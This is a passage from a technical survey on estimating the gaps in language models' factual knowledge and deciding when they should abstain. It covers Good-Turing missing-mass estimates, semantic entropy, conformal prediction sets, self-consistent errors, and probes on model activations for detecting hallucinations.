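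Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models to list all the facts they could about each of 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. They compared the replies with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' statements that the model produced. Some unsupported statements may be true, because the sources are incomplete. When the researchers required statements to follow a standard schema, precision rose substantially but recall fell. They also tested abstention directly with 100 made-up subjects, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", for which the only correct reply is an empty list.

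Another way to avoid extrapolation is to have a model write out as much of what it can say as possible. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that models wrote from memory, with checks on a sample of the claims.

Counts of this kind can help a developer find subjects about which a model has little information. If a model names most of the heart diseases in a catalogue but few of the metabolic ones, and many of the metabolic names it gives are false, the developer has good reason to test it on metabolic diseases before letting it answer questions about them. Comparing subjects within one model, with the same prompt and the same number of replies, avoids differences between models in how varied their replies are. The model may still have a stock list for one subject and not for another, so a low count should lead the developer to test the model with direct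 questions before deciding that it should abstain.

The estimated total cannot be used to judge a single answer, because it is the same whichever theorem the user asks about. Knowing a theorem's name is also different from understanding it, as Li and colleagues point out. ChatGPT-4o named Noether's theorem 29,583 times, so it has certainly learned the name, but it may still misstate the theorem or give the wrong date for its proof.

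## Resampling one question to see how many answers the model has

We can judge a single answer by asking the model the same question several times and counting the different answers it gives. Suppose we ask a model ten times where the composer Marta Vell (an invented person) was born. It names Graz four times, Linz twice, and Krems, Steyr, Villach and Wels once each. Only one town can be right, so at least six of the ten replies are wrong.

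Each distinct answer is an item, so n = 10, f1 = 4 and f2 = 1. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is f1/n = 0.4, so an eleventh reply has roughly a 40% chance of naming a new town. With only ten draws, this estimate is very rough.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Real replies vary in wording as well as content. If "Graz" and "Marta Vell was born in Graz" counted as different items, nearly every item would appear only once. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed putting two replies in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. "She was born in Graz" entails "She was born in Austria", but not the reverse, so they belong in different groups.

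A program takes the replies one at a time and adds each to a matching group, or starts a new group if none matches. To compare two replies, it uses a language model that labels whether one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. McCabe and colleagues checked this method against a person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's replies. The program and the person agreed on 85% of pairs when the replies had several meanings, and on 89% when all the replies meant the same thing.

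In a sample of ten, if the program mistakenly separates one "Graz" from the other three, the number of singletons rises to five and the estimated missing mass to 0.5. Looser matching rules can instead group different answers together. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) accepts a match if one reply entails the other and the reverse is at least neutral. A reply of "Austria" could then match both "Graz" and "Linz" and put them in one group.

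### Estimating the number of answers

The semantic alphabet size is the total number of different meanings a model might give in reply to a question. If k is the number of groups seen, the usual estimates of this size for the question about Marta Vell's birthplace are as follows.

| Method | Formula | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Groups seen | k | 6 |
| Coverage-based | k / (1 − f1/n) | 10 |
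| Chao, basic | k + f1²/(2f2) | 14 |
| Chao, bias-corrected | k + f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)) | 9 |

(Some versions multiply Chao's added term by (n − 1)/n, which would lower the last two totals to 13.2 and 8.7.)

McCabe and colleagues use the coverage-based total, which treats the share of probability seen as the share of categories seen. The estimate is right only if the unseen categories are, on average, as common as the seen ones. In this example, that would mean four unseen towns with a probability of 10% each. If the missing 40% were spread over 400 towns at 0.1% each, the true total would be 406.

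The coverage-based formula also divides by zero when all ten replies differ. To deal with this, McCabe and colleagues combine it with a spectral count, which Zhen Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024. This treats the replies as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to the average probability that one entails the other. The network has a matrix, the normalized Laplacian, whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ describe how the points cluster. The count is

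spectral count = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ).

The spectral count equals the number of groups when the groups are completely separate, and it can be smaller when they are partly similar. McCabe and colleagues' hybrid estimate is the larger of the coverage-based total and the spectral count. If every reply is different, the estimate is the spectral count alone.

The hybrid behaves oddly when replies vary a lot. Eight singletons and one doubleton give a total of 45. Ten different replies are stronger evidence of many answers, but they give a total of at most 10 because the spectral count can't exceed the number of replies.

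### Semantic entropy

The missing mass doesn't show how evenly the replies are divided. If five replies named Graz and five named Linz, the estimated missing mass would be zero, although at least half the replies would be wrong. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced together with the grouping method, takes the division into account:

semantic entropy = −Σ q ln q,

where q is the share of replies in each group. It is 0 when all the replies agree, 0.69 for an even split between two towns, and 2.30 when ten replies all differ. For Marta Vell it is 1.61, the same as for five equally common answers. The original version weights replies by the probabilities the model gave them. The plain version above needs only the replies, so it also works for models whose probabilities are hidden.

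Plain semantic entropy tends to be too low in small samples because unseen answers contribute nothing to it. McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall by treating the probability-weighted entropy of 100 replies as the true value. To correct for it, they adapted an ecological formula by Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen:

corrected entropy = −Σ Cq ln(Cq) / (1 − (1 − Cq)ⁿ).

C is the estimated sample coverage. Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen answers. The denominator is the chance that n draws would include the answer, so dividing by it gives rare answers more weight. With C = 0.6, the entropy for Marta Vell rises from 1.61 to 2.18, equivalent to about nine equally common answers. Chao and Shen set C to 1 − f1/n, whereas McCabe and colleagues set it to k divided by the hybrid total. The two values are equal in this example.

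The table shows the mean squared error with ten replies, averaged here over the five models they tested.

| Question set | Plain entropy | Chao and Shen's correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid was the most accurate for every model on every question set, with errors 31% to 64% smaller than those of plain entropy. This result shows only that the hybrid better predicts what 100 replies from the same model would look like.

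McCabe and colleagues also tested how well 11 measures distinguish wrong answers from right ones. They compared the measures' AUROC scores for each model on three of the question sets and combined the results into a ranking. The ranges below show the uncertainty in that ranking.

| Measure | Rank |
|---|---|
| Spectral count | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy, also calculated from a network of replies | 1–3 |
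| Hybrid count | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy, which uses the model's probabilities and ignores meaning | 3–4 |
| Hybrid-corrected entropy | 4–5 |
| SNNE, based on similarity between pairs of replies | 6 |
| Groups seen, coverage-based count, and the other three versions of semantic entropy | 7–11 |

The coverage-based count ranked no better than counting the groups, so the hybrid count's success probably comes mostly from its spectral part, which measures how similar the replies are, and not from the singletons. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the ranking might differ for larger models.

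### Working with only five replies

Ten replies cost about ten times as much as one. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, designed an estimator called SHADE for smaller samples. It replaces f1/n with

M = (f1/n)(1 − 2.08/n^0.7) + 4.1f2/n^1.7,

which gives a missing mass of 0.32 for Marta Vell, down from 0.40. SHADE also calculates its own count G from the network of replies. When the estimated sample coverage is high, it takes a weighted average of k/(1 − M) and G, which simplifies to k + M × G. With G = 7, the total would be about 8.2. When coverage is low, SHADE uses a smooth approximation to the larger of the two counts. It then adds a small correction and converts the result into an entropy.

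Pan and colleagues compared the estimated totals with the number of groups in 100 replies. They also measured how well each method detected wrong answers on four question sets.

| Replies | Average error, groups seen | Average error, coverage-based | Average error, SHADE | AUROC, plain entropy | AUROC, SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 3.44 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
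| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

SHADE gave the most accurate totals at every sample size, but its advantage in detecting wrong answers was small with five replies and gone by ten. Kernel language entropy ranked near the top in McCabe and colleagues' tests but was among the weakest methods here, so these rankings depend heavily on the models and questions.

### Ignorance and legitimate variety

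Suppose we ask the model to name an Austrian town and get the same ten replies as for Marta Vell. The missing mass, the totals and the entropy are unchanged, but now every reply is right. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that their measures indicate variety of meaning and do not directly measure error.

The POTATO set consists of 131 questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". The most open-ended, which asks for a piece by Beethoven, has several hundred. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and there was little correlation between the number of possible right answers and the number the model gave. We therefore can't predict how much a model's answers will vary just from the number of right answers a question has.

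Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method for this problem in 2024. According to Noorani and colleagues, it separates uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the question, and uses the first to decide when to abstain. Without such a split, a high missing mass is a good reason to abstain only when the question has a single right answer.

### Prediction sets with an "everything else" label

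Noorani and colleagues use the missing mass in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If none of the model's replies is right, no set drawn from them can contain the right answer. Noorani and colleagues therefore add a label, "everything else", that stands for every answer not in the sample. A set with this label always contains the right answer but gives the user very little information, so they try to use the label as rarely as possible.

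The method first decides how many replies to draw. One more draw reduces the expected missing mass by Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of each answer. An answer appears exactly twice in n + 2 draws with probability ½(n + 2)(n + 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ, so the number of doubletons gives an estimate of the reduction:

estimated reduction ≈ 2f2/n².

For Marta Vell this is 0.02, so an eleventh reply would lower the missing mass by about two percentage points. The method should stop when the reduction falls below a cut-off, which the researchers choose to keep the average number of replies within a budget. (The inequality in their printed algorithm points the other way, but their theorem makes the correct direction clear.) The estimate is zero whenever no answer has appeared exactly twice. This always happens after the first reply, so the rule needs a minimum number of replies. It also happens when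 ten replies all differ, which is when more sampling would be most useful.

Next, the method scores each answer. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" scores 2 minus the missing mass. Noorani and colleagues scaled the probabilities in their experiments so that they and the missing mass added up to 1. Graz then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and a score of 0.76. Linz scores 0.88, the other four towns score 0.94 each, and "everything else" scores 1.6.

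The final set contains every answer whose score is at or below a second cut-off. To find this cut-off, the researchers take a separate batch of questions with known answers and record the score of each correct answer, using the "everything else" score if the model never gave that answer. For a 90% guarantee, they choose a cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. A cut-off of 0.9 would give the set {Graz, Linz}, and one of 1.7 would include all six towns and "everything else".

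The guarantee holds as long as the new question comes from the same population as the questions used to set the cut-off. Inaccurate Good-Turing estimates make the sets less informative but don't invalidate the guarantee.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, CLM and SCOPE-Gen. They added the "everything else" label to both and gave all three methods the same average number of replies.

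| Task | Target rate | Sets with "everything else": CLM | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |

The advantage shrinks when the target is hard to reach. At a 90% target on the shapes task, the new method used the label in 76% of its sets, and CLM used it in 77%.

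The guarantee is also weaker than it looks for deciding when to abstain. If the system abstained whenever a set included "everything else", it would answer 24% of the questions on the shapes task at 90%. Sets with that label are never wrong, so all the misses, 10% of all questions, must fall within that 24%. The right answer would be missing from about 42% of the sets the system used.

### When a model repeats one wrong answer

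Semantic entropy, like the estimated missing mass, is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Sampling more answers may only make both estimates look more certain.

Such errors are common. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports how often small models gave the same answer eight times in a row to questions about company finances. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) took 50 replies from GPT-4.1 to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In a smaller check, Ding took ten replies per question from Claude Opus 4.7.

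| Model | Agreement required | Questions that met it | Share of those answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | all 8 replies | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | all 8 replies | 82% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | at least 80% of 10 | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | at least 80% of 50 | 77% | 48% |

When GPT-4.1 gave mostly the same answer each time it was asked a question, it was right 52% of the time. Under a penalty of L = 1, answering would be barely better than abstaining, and at L = 3 the model should abstain even though its replies agree. Some of the agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common choice stayed the same on only 56% of them. A few of the questions may also have had incorrect answer keys.

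Resampling also has trouble detecting consistent errors on open-ended questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random replies all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied between replies, but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors. An AUROC below 0.5 means that semantic entropy tended to rate these wrong answers as safer than right ones, which can happen because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while right answers sometimes vary.

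As the models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much less common, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in stronger models. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also finds that self-consistent errors are harder to detect than varying ones.

Models can make these errors even when they know the right answer. In *HACK* (2025), models had high certainty in 9–43% of the wrong answers they gave to questions they could answer correctly in other circumstances. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), gives a similar range of 10–40%.

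Resampling works better for obscure subjects. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) sorted replies by how consistent they were and how much probability the model gave them. On 115 questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, replies from all three models were most often low in both, which makes errors easy to spot. However, about 30% of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were high in both. Chauhan suggests that a model sometimes defaults to the usual answer for a type of question, such as "politician" when asked for someone's occupation.

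Chauhan also gave the models 500 questions that have no known answer. The models fabricated answers in 88–93% of cases, and none of the 15 measures tested, which included asking another model to judge the reply, did much better than chance. The paper attributes the measures' poor performance to confident, repeated fabrications. This is plausible for Llama-3-8B, which gave consistent, high-probability replies 62% of the time. For the other two models, the consistency measure gave every reply the same score, so it provides no evidence that they repeated themselves.

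A different model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of Ding's questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance.

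### Temperature and wording

The estimate also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A low temperature therefore favours tokens that were already likely.

Suppose each of the six towns is a single token and the model's true probabilities match the shares in our sample.

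| Temperature | Probability of "Graz" | Chance that all ten replies are "Graz" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 47% |

At a temperature of 0.25, about 57% of samples would contain no singletons, and so have an estimated missing mass of zero, although lowering the temperature does not add to the model's knowledge. Such a sample might be ten replies of "Graz", or eight of "Graz" and two of "Linz". McCabe and colleagues sampled at 1, *Confidently Wrong* at 0.7, and Tan and colleagues at 0.5, so we should not compare their rates of repeated errors directly. Lower temperatures do not explain all repeated errors, since *HACK* found similar results at 0.5 and 1.

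Ten replies to one prompt also show only how the model answers that wording of the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right when the question is rephrased from those that recur in every phrasing. A model might answer "Graz" every time to "Where was Marta Vell born?" and "Linz" every time to "What is Marta Vell's birthplace?". Each set of replies would have a missing mass of zero, and the disagreement would appear only when the two sets were combined. Ten draws spread over several wordings are therefore a better test than ten draws from one.

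Asking the model to reason before it answers can also make agreement among its replies a better sign that the answer is correct. When Ding's prompts asked for reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini's error rate on questions where at least 80% of its replies agreed fell from 39% to 28%.

Rewording can reveal more errors in some sets of questions than in others. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), errors on the medical test Med-HALT often changed with the prompt, as if the models were guessing. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, persisted after rewording. On 28% of Ding's questions, GPT-4.1 also gave everyone who tried them the same kind of confident wrong answer, even though each person wrote their own prompt.

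## Reading familiarity from a model's internal activity

If a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times it is asked a question, comparing the answers won't show that they are wrong. But the model's internal activity may still differ from its activity when it recalls a fact. Reading that activity takes one pass through the model and can be done before the model starts to answer.

### Activations, probes and features

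A model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called activations. By the last token of a name such as "Napoleon", these numbers carry information about the man as well as the word.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 with weights of 1, 0.5 and −2 give a total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. To find the weights, researchers collect labelled examples, such as names the model can and can't answer questions about. A program then adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

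A sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It is a small network that builds a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each a fixed pattern of activations, and approximates the model's activations x by combining a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Its training penalises both errors in the approximation and every a that isn't zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call each direction a feature, and work out what it represents from the text that activates it. They can also "steer" the model by adding a multiple of a feature to its activations, then see how the replies change.

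A probe score or a feature could serve as a count if it rose with the number of times the training corpus mentioned something.

### Predicting knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how much a model knows about a subject from the subject's name alone. They asked each model about five questions on each of 3,472 subjects and recorded the share it answered correctly. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model.

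On subjects the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at 0.32 at most. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because a few very famous subjects dominate raw page views. In a second task, predicting the share of correct claims in biographies, the logarithm of page views did almost as well as the probe for one model (0.65 against 0.66), though the probe did clearly better elsewhere.

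The probe seems to measure what the model has stored more than what it can recall. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia passages about one subject, its accuracy on that subject rose by 16 percentage points on average, and the probe's score rose by a similar amount. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their scores barely changed. For 85 of these other subjects, accuracy had dropped from 50% to 24%, but it almost fully recovered when the researchers copied the subject's activations past most of the later layers. The model still held the information but had stopped producing it, so a high score does not guarantee a correct answer.

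Those models date from 2019 to 2023. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether 12 newer models register familiarity as a quantity or only as a yes or no. The test used 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most viewed names from the invented ones, then checked whether its score also rose with page views among the real names.

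| Model family | Models | Correlation of score with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, built for Polish | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM, adapted to Polish | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

The probes separated real names from invented ones in all four families, but in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the score hardly distinguished obscure names from famous ones. Exposure to Polish text seems to explain the difference. Two of the PLLuM models started as general models, and further training on Polish raised their correlations from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. A probe on a model trained on little text about a subject may therefore give only a yes or no rather than a count.

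### Recovering a count from activations

Page views are only a stand-in for exposure. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared activations with counts from the training corpora of the open models OLMo and GPT-J. They studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. For some relations, a single linear formula fitted to eight examples can convert the activations for almost any subject into those for the right answer. To test a formula, they used it to edit the activations for, say, "Miles Davis" and checked whether the model's answer changed from "trumpet" to another musician's instrument.

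The formulas worked better for relations whose subjects and answers occur together more often in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.82. They worked almost perfectly once the subjects and answers occurred together more than about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J.

Merullo and colleagues then used the quality of the formulas to predict how often terms occur in the corpus. They fitted the predictor on one language model and tested it on the other. The table shows how often a prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count.

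| Basis of the prediction | Answer alone, tested on GPT-J | Answer alone, tested on OLMo | Subject with answer, tested on GPT-J | Subject with answer, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the formulas | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Model's probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The formulas help predict how often an answer such as "The Beatles" occurs. They did little or no better than guessing the average when predicting how often the subject and answer occur together, which is closer to a count of the fact itself. Individual errors could also be very large. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the formulas predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

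Good-Turing estimation depends on singletons, the facts seen exactly once, and this method is too coarse to find them. Its estimates may be off by a factor of ten, so they can't separate a fact seen once from one seen five times, and the researchers used only cases with counts above one. A model can also learn rare facts even when the formula for their relation works poorly. OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, although each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average and the formula worked 44% of the time.

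### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity in sparse-autoencoder features. They labelled the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs "known" if Gemma 2 correctly completed at least two facts about them and "unknown" if it got none right. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. One feature activated on known names of all four kinds, including "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another activated on unknown names, including the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men".

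Steering with these features can change whether the model abstains. Adding the unknown-name feature to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it abstain on a famous player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Deleting the unknown-name direction from the model's weights sharply reduced abstentions. The autoencoder had learned these features from the base model, so post-training probably linked abstention to a signal that already existed.

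Brzezinka obtained similar results in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, by steering along a familiarity direction. Steering one way raised abstentions on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered abstentions on unknown names from 73% to 0%. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the 12 models that abstained without being prompted to. Probes could also separate real from invented names in Qwen3-14B, but that model confidently made up answers to questions about obscure people. A familiarity signal does not lead to abstention unless training connects the two.

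In a 2025 article on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic described a connection between familiarity and abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for familiar people and known answers suppress it. The model abstained when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features. It replied "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

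Switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model abstain about Jordan, and most interventions that had an effect required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests this concern on Ferrando and colleagues' features. Che and Li confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering with the unknown-name feature causes abstention. They then copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one. This reproduced only a small fraction of the usual difference in abstention between the two questions, and the fraction rose only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. A separate refusal direction had an effect at natural values, so the test can detect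 such effects. Che and Li also cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

These results weaken the claim that the model relies on one feature to decide whether to abstain, but they don't rule out a mechanism spread over many features. They also matter less if the goal is only to predict errors, because a feature can predict errors without causing them. However, Ferrando and colleagues' best uncertainty feature predicted errors only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for telling right answers from wrong ones on questions that an earlier Gemma model chose to answer.

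### A familiar name and an unknown detail

Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It answered the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, by stating that it could not confidently name one.

A possible explanation is that Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features that are active by default. Once the model had started to answer, it named a plausible paper in his field. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the model eventually abstained. Batson's name activated none of the known-answer features, so the "can't answer" features stayed active.

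The error came from treating familiarity with a person as knowledge of that person's papers. Counting how often Karpathy's name appears in the corpus would have the same weakness.

Gottesman and Geva's probe has this limitation by design because it gives one score per subject. It may estimate that 55% of a model's statements about Napoleon will be true, but that score doesn't indicate whether the model can correctly name the military academy he attended. Under a penalty of L = 1, a model that used the score to decide when to abstain would answer every question about Napoleon, including those it gets wrong. At L = 3, it would answer none, even those it would get right.

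### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this problem is general, because a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the names "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together. It reaches that answer by much the same route as a correct one. If it instead invents a birthplace for someone it has no information about, its activity should look different.

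To test this, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked information about the subject from reaching later tokens and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA.

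| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but their share rose from about 1% on the least viewed subjects to 29% on the most viewed. A probe tested mainly on obscure names will therefore perform better in testing than it would for users who ask about famous people.

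The difference also limited what training could achieve. After the researchers trained LLaMA to abstain on unassociated errors, it abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it abstained on only 33% of new associated errors.

Some of the contrast follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those that depend little on the subject. Correct answers usually depend heavily on it, so the model's internal activity was likely to differ between the two. But page views, which come from outside the model, show the same pattern. Probes on activations also did better than chance on associated errors, so activations may carry some information about truth, though too little to rely on.

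### Detecting fabrications as the model writes

A score for the subject alone misses errors that depend on the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to score every token while the model writes. They had models produce long, detailed replies, then Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. The probe reads activations near the model's last layer, and an item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

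The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The stronger version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's parameters.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

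The probes were not trained on mathematics, where errors rarely involve unfamiliar names. They must therefore detect something besides familiarity. This could be a sign of truth or just of how hard a problem is.

On long factual replies, the stronger probe caught 72% of fabricated items while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. Suppose a set of replies contains 1,000 names and dates, 200 of them fabricated. The probe would flag 144 fabricated items and 80 supported ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false. Because the probe is meant to detect fabricated items, it may also miss a false connection between two real people.

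The labels limit how precisely anyone can measure this. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a test with inserted errors, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping a reply and abstaining whenever a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing fabrications meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this loss too large for practical use.

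### Probes on new subjects and new models

Probes often fail on material unlike their training examples. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested this in five models, using classifiers that read the activity of individual neurons. For each model, it trained one classifier on each of six fields of knowledge, then tested each classifier on every field. In all five models, the classifiers did worse outside their own field, which suggests that errors in different fields involve different neurons.

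*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that most of the signal is the difference between the average activations for true and false text, but that the direction of this difference changes with the field and with who wrote the text. A probe based on prepared pairs of true and false examples had an AUROC of 0.943 on such pairs, but the same direction scored 0.477, no better than chance, on text the model had generated itself.

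Brzezinka's probes transferred better between languages. Those trained on Polish questions worked almost as well on English questions about the same names. When the names were also new, the Bielik probes kept at least 98% of their performance, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74–93%.

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could detect fabrications in another model's text almost as well as in its own, with AUROC scores typically within 0.04. All the probes performed worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it contained true facts that the smaller model reading it had never learned. When one model reads another's text, the activations may reflect what the reading model has learned rather than what the writing model has.

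*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same arrangement for systems that consult documents before answering. A separate model reads the finished answer, and a probe on that model's activations detects whether the documents support it, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. The method can therefore check the output of a commercial model whose weights are secret. However, the probe measures agreement with the documents, so it does not estimate what the commercial model has learned.

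### How a probe differs from a Good-Turing estimate

The Good-Turing estimate needs no labels, and the error margin that Kalai and colleagues use holds for any population if the draws are independent. A probe has to learn from labelled examples, and its scores have no guaranteed accuracy. Researchers can measure its error rate on further labelled questions, but the result applies only to questions from the same population. Using a probe also requires access to the model's weights.

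A probe has an advantage for abstention because it can score questions individually, rather than only giving one average for a class of facts.

Nobody appears to have estimated a missing mass from activations, so the comparison between familiarity and a count remains an analogy. In principle, a probe could learn to estimate the probability that a particular fact is absent from the training corpus. If those probabilities were calibrated, their average over a random sample of users' questions would estimate the missing mass. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for three questions would give an estimate of 0.4. Training such a probe would require an open corpus and a reliable way to identify facts missing from it.

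The probes described here were mostly trained on whether a model's answers or statements were correct. Averaging their scores would at best estimate how often the model is wrong, including about facts in the corpus that it forgot or failed to recall. This error rate is different from the missing mass, though it is closer to what is needed for deciding when to abstain.

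## Turning an estimate into an abstention rule and testing it

A missing mass describes a whole class of facts, while probe scores and counts of distinct answers each have their own scale. To use any of these measures for abstention, a developer has to convert it into the chance that a particular answer is right, then compare that chance with the threshold t = L/(1 + L).

### How the choice of class changes the decision

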